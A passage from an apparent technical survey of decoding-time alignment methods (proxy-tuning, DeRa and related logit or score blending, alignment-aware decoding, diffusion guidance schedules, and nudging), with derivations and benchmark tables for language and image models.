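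The accuracy results depend on GPT-4's fact-checking. When GPT-4 and paid human checkers both reviewed 100 answers, they agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any error. The researchers examined 30 of the disagreements closely and agreed with GPT-4 in 77% of them. This is some evidence that GPT-4's checks are reliable, but the disagreements also show that the errors were hard to judge.

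### The Llama-2 results

Liu, Han and colleagues tested the method on standard benchmarks. They used the 7B Llama-2 chat model and its base to steer the 13B and 70B base models, then compared the results with Meta's chat models at those sizes. AlpacaFarm consists of open-ended instructions, GSM of arithmetic word problems, and TruthfulQA of questions that invite common misconceptions. The last column gives the percentage of written answers that were both true and informative.

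| Model | AlpacaFarm win rate | GSM | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | TruthfulQA, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B chat | 82.5 | 23.0 | 55.9 | 81.3 |
| 13B base | 2.1 | 6.6 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| 13B proxy-tuned | 83.4 | 26.4 | 57.4 | 82.0 |
| 13B chat | 87.3 | 32.4 | 61.6 | 80.4 |
| 70B base | 3.7 | 9.6 | 42.3 | 53.9 |
| 70B proxy-tuned | 88.0 | 32.0 | 59.2 | 85.1 |
| 70B chat | 90.4 | 51.8 | 68.3 | 79.6 |

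Averaged over these tests and one for toxic language, proxy-tuning closed 91% of the gap between the base and chat models at 13B and 88% at 70B. These models are weak by today's standards, so the share of the gap closed matters more than the scores.

The results vary widely by benchmark. At 70B, proxy-tuning closed 97% of the gap on AlpacaFarm but only 53% on GSM, where it raised accuracy from 9.6 to 32.0 and direct tuning reached 51.8. The base models' scores are also artificially low because their prompts had no worked examples and they often failed to address the question at all, so almost any tuned model closes much of the gap. By the same measure, the 7B chat model alone closes about 76% of the gap between the 70B base and chat models. The large model adds only the remaining improvement, which is real but much less than 88% of the gap.

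Proxy-tuning beat direct tuning on the written version of TruthfulQA, but direct tuning was clearly ahead on the multiple-choice version. At 70B, 92.3% of proxy-tuning's written answers were true, compared with 85.8% of the chat model's, and the two were informative about equally often. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights may damage knowledge that proxy-tuning leaves intact. Some of the advantage may also come from the small model's cautious way of answering, since the 7B chat model beat the 70B chat model on the written test too.

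### When tuning teaches skills or facts

The method also works with models tuned for one task. Liu, Han and colleagues trained a 7B model on trivia questions and used it to steer the 70B base model, whose accuracy rose from 45.2% to 62.7%. The small model alone scored 55.8%, and a 70B model trained directly scored 63.1%. The small model mostly needed to supply the form of the answer, and more of the facts could then come from the large one.

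On code, however, the steered base models beat the small model alone in only one of four comparisons. The small model was CodeLlama-7B-Python, which Meta made by training Llama-2 7B further on large amounts of code. On CodexEval, a test of writing Python functions, it solved 68.9% of problems within ten attempts, compared with 65.7% for the steered 13B model and 70.7% for the steered 70B model. On DS-1000, a set of programming questions from Stack Overflow, it scored 53.6%, compared with 42.8% and 50.6% for the steered models. Liu, Han and colleagues suspect that more general pretraining stops being useful once a model has specialised. In terms of the derivation, the code model's offset contains a good deal of new skill as well as a preference for certain answers, and there is less reason to expect that skill to combine well with a model that lacks it.

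They also steered GPT-3.5, whose weights are private, to answer questions about recent news. OpenAI's service returned only the five most likely tokens at each step and couldn't continue a partly written answer, so they used only multiple-choice questions with single-letter answers. They had trained the small model on news articles retrieved for those same questions, which raised its accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Steering passed on a little of this new knowledge, raising GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%.

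### Which tokens change most

Liu, Han and colleagues calculated how much more likely each token chosen by the proxy-tuned 13B model was than under the 13B base model alone. In the equations of GSM solutions, the average increase in probability was 0.131 to the left of the equals sign and 0.056 to the right. The left side requires deciding what to calculate, while the right side has one correct result. They take this as evidence that tuning contributes more to reasoning than to facts. Some of the difference may arise because the right side leaves less room for an increase. Once "16 − 3 =" is written, a base model probably already gives "13" a high probability.

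On TruthfulQA, proxy-tuning most increased the probability of words such as "There", "While", "common" and "provide", which mostly reflect style and stance. They typically appeared in phrases that correct a misconception ("is a common myth"), add a qualification or decline to answer.

Mitchell and colleagues instead compared the up-scaled model with the small chat model, and found large changes at only a few tokens. In an answer about cauliflower, one of these changes was to the number of calories. The two findings are consistent because the formula can be read in two ways. The offset gives the large base model the manner of a chat model. Equivalently, the difference between the large and small base models adds knowledge to the small chat model.

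### Offsets from reasoning models

*RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same formula to models trained to reason at length, using Qwen2.5 models that had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. On average, the offset from the 14B pair gave the 32B base model 84.8% of the improvement from direct training, and the offset from the 7B pair gave 63.4%. On MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, the 14B pair raised the base model's accuracy from 68.6% to 80.7%, compared with 81.3% for direct training. On the much harder AIME 2024 competition, it raised accuracy from 3.3% to 18.3%, compared with 27.6% for direct training.

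They also tested whether tuning changes small and large models in the same way. They fed the same solutions to pairs of different sizes and measured how similar the offsets were in direction. More of the improvement carried over when the offsets were more similar. This is the most direct evidence on whether a small model's reward suits a large one, although it comes from one model family and 50 mathematics problems. The base models would have chosen more than 95% of the tokens in the trained models' solutions, so the offset needed to be right for only a few tokens.

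In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) tried a harder transfer, steering Qwen2.5-32B with a 1.5B model that had learned to imitate the long solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The steered model's average score on six tests in mathematics, science and code was 21.5% higher than that of the large model alone. This closed only 30% of the gap to a 32B model trained on 800,000 such solutions, and 45% of the gap to one trained on 1,000. On AIME 2024, the steered model scored 22.5%, compared with 45.8% for the stronger of the two trained models.

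The smaller share is probably due both to the guide's size, about a twentieth of the large model's, and to the nature of the change, since long reasoning requires more than a few different words. Zhang and colleagues also trained the guide further on examples where one of the two models was right and the other wrong, to teach it to correct the large model's mistakes and leave its correct answers alone. This raised the average gain to 24.2%, but the extra training used only mathematics, and the score on code fell slightly.

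### Models with different tokenisers

Proxy-tuning originally required a common vocabulary, which often meant models from one family. Developers divide text into tokens differently, so a word that is one token in one model may be two in another, and there is then no matching pair of logits to subtract. Zhang and colleagues matched each token to the most similarly spelled token in the other vocabulary. With that approximation, their Qwen guide improved large models from three other families.

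*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the approximation. A byte is the basic unit of stored text, and every model's tokens spell out bytes. The paper's program finds all the valid ways to divide the text so far into tokens, allowing the last token to run past the end. It calculates the probability of each division, then adds up the probabilities of those that continue with the same byte, which gives a distribution over the next byte. Doing this for all three models gives them the same small vocabulary, so the proxy-tuning formula can be applied to bytes. The drawback is that the models have to write one byte at a time.

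Researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from Meta, with the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo2-1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B base | OLMo2-1B tuned | Llama-3.1-8B proxy-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (following instructions) | 0.88 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU (questions across many subjects) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

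On arithmetic and general knowledge, the combination beat both models by more than 20 points. On following instructions, it only equalled the small tuned model. Mitchell and colleagues had found roughly the same division of labour, but here the models came from two unrelated developers. The comparison doesn't include a directly tuned Llama-3.1-8B, so it doesn't measure how much of the benefit of direct tuning the method captures.

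### Training the offset into the large model

Work from 2026 uses the offset during training, so that only one model has to run afterwards. Feng, Gao and colleagues let the large model write its own answers and reward each token by how much more likely tuning made it in the small model. A penalty with strength $\alpha$ keeps the large model near its starting point. The ideal result is

$$p(x\mid c)\;\propto\;p_L(x\mid c)\left(\frac{p_S^{+}(x\mid c)}{p_S(x\mid c)}\right)^{1/\alpha},$$

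which for $\alpha=1$ is exactly the whole-answer version of proxy-tuning. In practice they too credit each token separately, without counting its effect on later ones, so the gap between tokens and whole answers remains.

In their experiments, learning from the difference between a small model's tuned and untuned versions worked better than imitating the tuned version. A 7B reasoning model that started at 56.7% on AIME 2024 fell to about 50% when it learned to imitate a tuned 1.5B model, which scored 51.3%. It rose to 63.1% when it learned from the difference. A 4B model that was already far ahead of the small one improved from 72.5% to 77.6%. A small model can therefore provide a useful reward for a stronger model, at least on mathematics problems, where the correct answer is the same for both.

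Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) independently reached a similar result in *Proxy OPD*. They explain that imitating a small tuned model passes on both what tuning changed and the differences that already existed between the small and large base models. Subtracting the small base model removes those older differences. When they transferred training from a 1.7B model to an 8B model, their method beat plain imitation by 8.3 points in mathematics and 3.4 in code. They also combined separately trained offsets for mathematics, code and instruction-following in one large model. Compared with using each offset alone, this improved mathematics and code but worsened instruction-following.

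## Blending both models at every step with an adjustable weight

Proxy-tuning borrows a small pair's offset because the large model has no tuned version of its own. If a tuned version does exist, adding its own offset to its starting point simply reproduces it, unless the offset also has a weight $\lambda$:

$$z=z_{\text{ref}}+\lambda\,(z_{\text{aligned}}-z_{\text{ref}})=(1-\lambda)\,z_{\text{ref}}+\lambda\,z_{\text{aligned}}.$$

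Here $z_{\text{ref}}$ stands for the logits of the reference model, which for text is usually the instruction-tuned checkpoint. A weight of 0 gives the reference model, a weight of 1 gives the aligned model, and weights in between interpolate. Weights above 1 extrapolate, moving the output further in the direction that tuning moved it. In the earlier three-token example, the first token has a probability of 76% with an equal blend and 98.5% with a weight of 1.5.

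### Imitating a different KL penalty

Liu, Guo and colleagues introduced this method for language models in 2024 as decoding-time realignment (DeRa). Developers normally train several models to find a good value for $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty. With DeRa, they train one model and vary the strength when generating text.

The justification comes from the implicit reward. At the optimum, the ratio of aligned to reference probability is proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. Raising that ratio to the power $\lambda$ gives $\exp(\lambda r/\beta)$, which is what training with a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$ would have produced:

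$$p^*_{\beta/\lambda}(x\mid c)\;\propto\;p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\left(\frac{p^*_{\beta}(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

A weight of 0.5 therefore imitates doubling the penalty, and a weight of 2 imitates halving it. Zhu, Xie and colleagues explain in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* that DeRa only approximates this formula because, like proxy-tuning, it combines logits one token at a time.

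Zhu and colleagues tested DeRa at a weight of 2 on four models they tuned with DPO. Arena-Hard measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers on difficult requests. The second-turn score on MT-Bench is a rating out of 10 for how well the model handles a follow-up question.

| Model | Arena-Hard: reference | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: DeRa | MT-Bench turn 2: reference | MT-Bench turn 2: DPO | MT-Bench turn 2: DeRa |
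|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 2.0 | 11.6 | 19.8 | 5.53 | 6.51 | 5.30 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.6 | 26.2 | 36.3 | 6.43 | 7.28 | 7.45 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.8 | 15.6 | 9.9 | 5.30 | 6.68 | 6.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 | 45.5 | 58.0 | 7.01 | 7.80 | 8.28 |

Extrapolation helped both larger models on both tests, which suggests that their original tuning had changed them too little. The smaller models fared worse. The 3B model won more often on Arena-Hard but handled follow-up questions slightly worse than before preference tuning. The comparison includes no model retrained at half the penalty, so it can't show how closely DeRa approximates retraining.

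DeRa roughly doubles the time and memory required because two models have to run. Zhu and colleagues reduce the memory use with inference-time realignment (InRa), which gets both sets of logits from one model. They copy the model's bottom layer, set the copy so that it initially changes nothing, and insert it before the other layers. They then train only the copy. During generation, they run the text through the model both with and without the added layer and blend the two sets of logits.

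At a weight of 1, InRa performed about as well as full DPO. The Llama 8B model's Arena-Hard score rose smoothly with the weight, from 14.0 at 0.5 to 24.4 at 1 and 34.3 at 2. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, raising the weight from 0.5 to 2 increased the first-turn score from 8.17 to 8.51 but steadily lowered the second-turn score from 7.53 to 5.58, so a user who looked only at single answers would miss the decline.

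The weight can also be negative. Zhu and colleagues trained an added layer to make a 7B reasoning model answer briefly. When they gave the layer a negative weight, the model reasoned for longer than it originally had, and its average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose by nearly 4%.

A model can also be trained to match the blend, which avoids running both models during generation. Zhu and colleagues used a 1.5B reasoning model as the reference and a version that other developers had trained further as the aligned model, then trained the reference for 200 steps to match the blend. With a weight of 1.5, the trained model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition was 41.25%, compared with 30.0% for the reference and 37.5% for the aligned model. The gain over the aligned model is only about one problem out of 30. With a weight of 10, the trained model used about half as many tokens as the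 reference and was roughly as accurate.

### Choosing the token that tuning favoured most

As $\lambda$ grows, the offset outweighs everything else, and the most likely token becomes the one whose probability tuning raised by the largest factor. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on this limit. The method always picks the token with the highest ratio of aligned to reference probability, among tokens that are at least a tenth as likely under the aligned model as that model's most likely token.

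Without the shortlist, the method typically produces degenerate text. A word needed for grammar may be very likely under both models, so its ratio is near 1 and it is unlikely to be selected. A tiny change in probability can also give an enormous ratio to a token with almost no probability under the reference model.

Berdoz and colleagues' reason for going this far is that even a perfectly tuned model keeps its reference model's habits. For two answers $x^1$ and $x^2$,

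$$\log\frac{p^*(x^1\mid c)}{p^*(x^2\mid c)}=\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x^1\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^2\mid c)}+\frac{r(c,x^1)-r(c,x^2)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model makes the worse answer 20 times as likely as the better one, and the better one's reward is higher by $2\beta$. Tuning multiplies the better answer's odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the worse answer is still about 2.7 times as likely. Selecting by the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference model's removes the reference model's preference, so the better answer is chosen.

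They tested the method on four Llama and Qwen models tuned on six preference datasets, with a separate reward model as judge. It beat the aligned model's own most likely text in 60% to 99% of comparisons, and an ordinary extrapolated blend of the same two models in 52% to 89%. Its advantage depends on the right reference model. When they replaced the 8B model's own reference with an unrelated 1B chat model, the reward on one dataset fell from 19.3 to 13.1.

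Reward-model scores are doubtful evidence for a method that maximises an implicit reward, so the human evidence matters more. Forty people made 502 comparisons of answers from a 3B model. They preferred alignment-aware decoding to the aligned model's ordinary output 58.7% of the time and to the extrapolated blend 70.8% of the time. The 502 comparisons were split among four rival methods, so the 58.7% result is only modest evidence of an improvement. The extrapolated blend had a higher reward than the ordinary output, 10.0 against 8.5, but people did not rank it higher.

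The method also works in fewer cases than its average results suggest. On one dataset, GPT-4 preferred the smallest model's ordinary output to its alignment-aware output. Results were mixed for models tuned with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains against a separate reward model. Berdoz and colleagues explain that this training does not preserve the probability gap their method uses.

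### Why blending each step differs from blending whole outputs

DeRa's formula describes whole outputs, but the program blends the two models one token at a time. A small example shows that these calculations differ.

A base model and its aligned version both start by writing A or B with equal probability. After A, the two models assign the same probabilities to everything that follows. After B, the base model writes D with probability 0.9 and E with probability 0.1, while the aligned model does the reverse. With a weight of 0.5, blending multiplies the square roots of the two models' probabilities and rescales the results to sum to 1.

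| Output | Base | Aligned | Blended at each step | Blended as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| B, then D | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| B, then E | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |

The models agree at the first step, so step-by-step blending picks A half the time. Blending whole outputs gives A a value of $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}=0.5$ and each of the other two outputs $\sqrt{0.45\times0.05}=0.15$. The total is 0.8, so the probability of A is $0.5/0.8=62.5\%$.

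The difference comes from the rescaling. After B, the blended values for D and E are 0.3 each and add up to 0.6. Step-by-step blending scales them up to one and thereby discards the information that the models disagree on this branch. In general, if $Z_t$ is the total before rescaling at step $t$, then

$$p_{\text{whole}}(x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{steps}}(x)\prod_t Z_t .$$

Every $Z_t$ is 1 where the models agree. Where they disagree, $Z_t$ is less than 1 for weights between 0 and 1, so step-by-step blending samples those branches too often. For weights above 1, $Z_t$ is greater than 1 and those branches are sampled too rarely.

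Extrapolation can make the error much worse. With a weight of 2 in the same example, the value of B followed by E is $0.45^2/0.05=4.05$, against 0.5 for A. Whole-output blending picks A only 11% of the time, while step-by-step blending still picks it half the time. The implicit reward strongly favours E, so a model retrained with half the penalty would learn to write B to reach E. Step-by-step blending doesn't account for this because it compares the models only on the next token. Proxy-tuning has the same kind of error, but here it occurs even though both sets of logits come from models of the same family and size.

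### Changing the weight as an image forms

For images, blending acts on the score, the gradient of the log-probability of a noisy picture. The score gives the direction of a small change that would make the picture more likely, and the network's noise estimate is equivalent to it up to sign and scale. A weighted sum of scores is therefore the image counterpart of a weighted sum of logits.

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, vary the weight during generation. Their annealed importance guidance uses

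$$s(x_t,t)=\gamma(t)\,s_{\text{base}}(x_t,t)+(1-\gamma(t))\,s_{\text{tuned}}(x_t,t),$$

where $\gamma$ falls from 1 at the start of generation to 0 at the end. The base model explores different compositions first, and the tuned model then moves the picture towards a nearby version with a high reward. The schedule is

$$\gamma(t)=1-\left(\frac{T-t}{T}\right)^{p}.$$

With $p=1$, the base model's weight falls in a straight line. With $p=2$, which Jena and colleagues used in their user study, the weight is still 94% a quarter of the way through, 75% at the halfway point and 44% at three quarters. Higher values of $p$ keep the weight high for longer.

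A step-shaped schedule turns this method into a stage switch. If $\gamma(t)=1$ for $t>T'$ and $\gamma(t)=0$ for $t\le T'$, the formula uses only the base model before the handover point and only the tuned model after it, which is exactly combined generation. Jena and colleagues list a step function among possible schedules but leave it for future work. Sorokin and colleagues in effect carried out that work.

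Jena and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL on PickScore and, separately, on HPSv2, then compared their blend, annealed guidance, with two other ways of limiting the tuning. One was a KL penalty during training, which took 32 GPU-hours for each strength they tried. The other scaled down the weight changes made by tuning, which takes little compute but affects early and late steps alike. Annealed guidance gave the best trade-off between reward and diversity for the models tuned on PickScore, but its advantage was smaller for those tuned on HPSv2.

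In the user study, 36 people cast more than 1,500 votes and judged the blended images more varied and better-looking than images from the tuned model alone. The match to the prompt did not improve much. Jena and colleagues attribute this to the method's assumption that every composition the base model produces has a high-reward version nearby. That assumption usually holds for style, but it may fail when the prompt asks for three cats and the base model has already laid out two. Unlike DeRa, the method isn't designed to imitate a particular training penalty.

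### Keeping one weight throughout

Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, keep the weight $w$ constant and mostly study values above 1:

$$\hat s(x_t,t)=(1-w)\,s_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)+w\,s_{\text{tuned}}(x_t,t).$$

The formula is adapted from classifier-free guidance, with the tuned model's estimate replacing the one made with a prompt and the reference model's estimate replacing the one made without. Jin and colleagues use the same argument as for DeRa to show that the target distribution for the finished image is the one a penalty of $\beta/w$ would give.

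The paper's clearest example of the trade-off comes from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, tuned to write legible text in pictures. A text-recognition program measured how accurately the words came out, and a separate model rated each picture's appearance.

| Weight $w$ | Text accuracy | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 54.3% | 5.40 |
| 0.4 | 78.5% | 5.28 |
| 1 (tuned) | 88.6% | 5.20 |
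| 1.6 | 91.0% | 5.13 |
| 2.8 | 93.0% | 5.00 |

A weight of 0.4 gives about 70% of the gain in accuracy with 60% of the loss in appearance. Extrapolating to a weight of 2.8 corrects more than a third of the remaining errors but doubles the loss in appearance.

On other tasks the extra gain was smaller or shrank when the weight was too high. On GenEval, which checks whether objects, counts, colours and positions match the prompt, the score rose from 64.4 with the reference model to 93.2 after tuning, then to 94.4 at a weight of 1.4. When the reward favoured images that are hard to compress, the compression ratio peaked at 1.43 with a weight of 1.6 and fell to 1.37 at a weight of 3.

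Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026) arrive at the same formula in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* but recommend it for a different reason. Long preference tuning tends to overfit, so they tune only briefly and amplify the small change during generation. They report higher rewards, better FID and more variety than with ordinary DPO. Extrapolation therefore need not reduce variety compared with a fully tuned model, as long as the tuned model in the blend has changed only a little.

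The second version trains one model on preferred images and another on rejected images, then adds a multiple of the difference between their scores to the base model's score. In principle, the same difference could guide another base model, much as proxy-tuning transfers a logit offset.

### How large the error is for images

The gap between steps and whole outputs also exists for images. Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Blend*, derive the exact change that ideal tuning makes to the base model's score:

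$$u_\beta(x_t,t)=\nabla_{x_t}\log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp\!\big(r(x_0)/\beta\big)\,\big|\,x_t\big].$$

The average is over all the finished images $x_0$ that the base model might produce from the noisy image $x_t$. Training with a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$ would put $\lambda r/\beta$ inside the exponential, whereas blending multiplies the whole expression by $\lambda$. The two calculations agree if the noisy image fully determines the reward, but generally differ if several outcomes remain possible.

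The example with A and B shows why. Let the reward $r$ of each output be the log of the ratio of its aligned probability to its base probability, with $\beta=1$. The base model's average of $\exp(r)$ is 1 after both A and B, so the two openings look equally good. But its average of $\exp(r/2)$ is 1 after A and 0.6 after B, and that difference can't be calculated from the two equal averages.

Cheng and colleagues simplify the problem by replacing the log of the average exponential with the plain average of $r/\beta$. That average scales in proportion to $\lambda$, so blending is correct apart from an error term. They prove an upper bound on the error. The bound depends on how sensitive the unpredictable part of the reward is to small changes in the noisy picture, how widely $\exp(r/\beta)$ varies among possible outcomes, and how much a change in the noisy picture alters those outcomes beyond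 shifting them. All three shrink as the image becomes clear, so the error is likely to be largest in the early steps, when the composition settles. The bound also grows as $\beta$ becomes very small, and they warn that the method might then fail.

Their experiments are the most direct test of the idea because they compare blending with retraining. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward and trained further models at other penalty strengths. As the weight changed, the average reward from blending closely followed that of the retrained models. However, the tuning used only 25 simple prompts, mostly about coloured objects, and similar average rewards don't guarantee similar distributions of images.

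Jin and colleagues acknowledge two gaps in their argument. Blending the scores at each noise level doesn't guarantee that the images follow the blended distribution. The link to $\beta/w$ also assumes that training reached its optimum and the optimum has the standard form. GRPO, which produced several of their tuned models, has an optimum of a different form. In a one-dimensional test, the blended samples matched the predicted distributions closely, but the test had only two clusters of points and a simple linear reward.

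### An exact solution to a different objective

Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, remove the error by changing what tuning should achieve. Their method, MSDDA, judges each denoising step by the reward to expect if the base model, and not the tuned one, completes the picture. If $Q$ is that expected reward, the best distribution for the next step is

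$$p^*(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\;\propto\;p_{\text{base}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,\exp\!\big(Q(x_t,x_{t-1})/\beta\big).$$

An average of weighted rewards equals the weighted average of the rewards, so $Q$ can be combined without any approximation. Each denoising step is also a draw from a normal distribution, and a weighted product of normal distributions is again normal. For models with means $\mu_i$, variances $\sigma_i^2$ and weights $w_i$ that add up to one, the blended step has

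$$\sigma_w^2=\Big(\sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sigma_i^2}\Big)^{-1},\qquad \mu_w=\sigma_w^2\sum_i\frac{w_i}{\sigma_i^2}\,\mu_i .$$

Models with a smaller variance have more influence on the blended mean. For example, if two equally weighted models have means of 0 and 10 and variances of 1 and 4 for one pixel, the blended mean is 2, whereas a simple weighted average would be 5. If the variances are equal, the formula reduces to the simple weighted average in Diffusion Blend.

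The theorem concerns several models tuned on different rewards, but it also covers blending with the base model, because the base model is the best solution for a reward of zero. The theorem doesn't allow negative weights, so it doesn't cover extrapolation.

The proof is exact only for the step-level objective, which can prefer different outputs from the aligned model. In the example with A and B, the base model usually follows B with D, which has a low reward. The step-level objective scores B by what the base model would write next, so its optimum picks B just 15% of the time. The aligned model picks B half the time because it reliably follows B with E. MSDDA therefore avoids the approximation by not crediting early steps for improvements that tuning makes later.

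Zhang, Wang and Zou also tuned their test models with DPOK, an existing method that optimises the reward of the finished image, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to those models. MSDDA still performed well. With equal weight on prompt match and appearance, it scored 0.61 for prompt match and 0.26 for appearance, compared with 0.38 and 0.04 for averaging the two models' parameters and 0.22 and −0.15 for the base model. They did not test Diffusion Blend, because the two tuned models had different variances. MSDDA uses the same sampling procedure as DeRaDiff, an earlier extension of DeRa to images, which they criticise for blending each step without a theoretical justification.

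### Random switching as a substitute for blending

Running two image models at every step takes about twice as long as running one. Cheng and colleagues avoid most of the extra time by choosing one model at random at each step, with probabilities equal to the blending weights. They prove that, in the limit of very small steps, this gives the same distribution of pictures as blending. Each small step changes the picture only slightly, so the random choices average out.

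In a test with two tuned models at equal weights, blending took 11.1 seconds per image and scored 0.27 for prompt match and 0.21 for appearance. Random switching took 5.6 seconds and scored 0.31 and 0.14. The base model scored −0.22 and −0.14. Random switching therefore kept most of the benefit at almost the speed of a single model, although the balance shifted toward prompt match. It can't replace extrapolation, which would require choosing one model with a negative probability.

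The result doesn't hold for text, where a single token can change the rest of the answer. Choosing one of the two language models at random for each token averages their probabilities instead of their logits. In the three-token example, that gives the first token a probability of 67%, compared with 76% from blending.

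## Nudging: an aligned model steps in where the base model is unsure

Blending runs both models for every token, although a base model and its aligned version agree on most of them. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) lets the base model write alone until it is unsure of the next word, then has a small aligned model supply that word. This is hard switching, with a router that checks only the probability of the base model's most likely token. The aligned model can be a tenth of the base model's size and can come from a different developer. The paper uses "alignment" to mean following instructions rather than conforming to human values.

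### How a nudge works

Before each token, the program looks at the base model's highest next-token probability,

$$u_t=\max_w\, p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x_{<t}).$$

If $u_t$ is at or above a threshold $\gamma$, the base model writes its top token. Otherwise, the aligned model reads the question and the answer so far, in its own chat format, and drafts up to 16 tokens. The program normally keeps only the first word of the draft, and the base model resumes from there. Fei and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4, though results were fairly steady from 0.2 to 0.5.

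A word here means everything up to the next space, so "Sure," includes its comma. Inserting a single token worked less well than inserting a whole word. On arithmetic problems, the Llama-2 chat model usually opened with "Sure", which the base model then turned into "Surely", and the answer usually got worse. Whole words also make it easier to pair models with different vocabularies, because the program only passes text between the models, whereas proxy-tuning has to match their logits.

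The program uses the rest of the 16-token draft to decide when to stop. If the aligned model finishes its answer within those tokens, the program keeps the whole draft and stops. Two other rules prevent loops. The program discards a long stretch from the base model if the same stretch already appears in the answer, and it stops if the aligned model supplies the same word three times in a row.

One weakness of this method is that the aligned model can end the answer only where the base model is unsure. In one sample, a nudged OLMo model picked the correct option in a multiple-choice question, then wrote a new question about how many letters the alphabet has and ended with "The answer is 26."

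### Where base models are unsure

The method relies on base models being unsure at the positions where alignment would change what they write. To test this, Fei and colleagues had large aligned models write answers. At each position, they gave the base model the same text and checked how highly it ranked the aligned model's top token. They counted the position as one where alignment changes the choice if that token ranked below third.

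They illustrate this with made-up numbers. Suppose the base model gives "25" a probability of 0.3, "Answer" and "The" 0.2 each, and "Let" 0.1, while the aligned model gives "Let" 0.9. The aligned model's choice ranks fourth for the base model, so the position counts.

They measured this for three pairs of models on arithmetic problems, general knowledge questions and open-ended requests, with 200 examples of each. For Llama-2-70B on the arithmetic problems, the base model's top probability was below 0.5 at fewer than 15% of positions, but those positions included over 90% of the ones where the aligned model's top token was different. Across the three pairs, when the base model's top probability was below 0.1, the two models' top tokens differed more than 90% of the time.

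Part of this pattern follows from the definition. When a model spreads its probability over many tokens, the top few have similar probabilities, and a small change can move the fourth into first place. If the top token has a probability of 95%, the fourth can have at most 1.7%, so tuning would have to change the model's probabilities much more to put it first. The measurement predicts well where the chosen word will change, but it doesn't show that tuning alters the model's probabilities most in those places.

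Nudging also requires the small aligned model to be a fair substitute for a large one. For Llama-2 and Google's Gemma-2, the large aligned model's top token was among the small one's top three at 58% to 88% of the relevant positions, depending on the task. For OLMo, it was only 38% to 47%. Nudging uses the small model's first choice, which probably matches the large model's less often.

### A sample answer

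The paper's main example is to work out how many of the 39 girls and 4 boys trying out for a basketball team don't make the cut if 26 get called back. Llama-2-70B on its own gave a wrong number without any working.

With nudging, Llama-2-13B-chat wrote "Sure," and "I'd" because the base model was unsure how to begin. The base model continued until it was unsure again, and the chat model wrote "So," and "let's". The base model then worked through the problem in steps and reached the right answer, 17. The chat model's four words contain no arithmetic, but they led the base model to show its working. Most nudges are formatting marks such as "1." or opening words such as "Great", "In" and "Here", and the base model writes most of the facts and reasoning.

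### Results in three model families

Fei and colleagues tested the models on eleven benchmarks covering mathematics, common sense, general knowledge and simple puzzles, using a plain instruction with no worked examples. The table gives average scores.

| Family | Large base model alone | Small aligned model alone | Nudged | Large aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B base, 7B aligned) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
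| Gemma-2 (27B base, 2B aligned) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B base, 1B aligned) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

In most cases, only about 10% of the tokens came from the small model. For Gemma-2, replacing 5% of the base model's tokens recovered 93% of the large aligned model's performance. Nudging also closed 93% of the gap between the base and aligned models. The 2B aligned model closes 70% of that gap on its own, so the large base model contributes the remaining 23 points.

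Last-letter concatenation is a puzzle in which the model joins the last letters of several words. The base model Gemma-2-27B solved 6.7% of these puzzles alone, and the 2B aligned model solved 4.7%. Together they solved 86.0%, more than the 82.0% solved by the large aligned model.

The averages depend heavily on a few tasks like this one. Another is coin flip, where the model must say whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or haven't turned it over. The large aligned Llama-2 and Gemma-2 models tended to reply that the chance was 50%, and scored 38.3% and 11.3%. Without these two puzzles, Llama-2-70B-chat leads the nudged model by 61.6 to 60.0, and the aligned Gemma-2-27B leads by 80.6 to 71.6. Nudged OLMo leads only because of one set of arithmetic problems, on which it scored 71.1% and the large aligned model scored 32.8%. Without that set, the aligned model is ahead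 by two points. Nudging therefore gets close to the large aligned model in two of the three families, but doesn't generally match it.

On open-ended requests, GPT-4o rated the nudged models' answers about as highly as those of the large aligned models.

### How much of the gain is format

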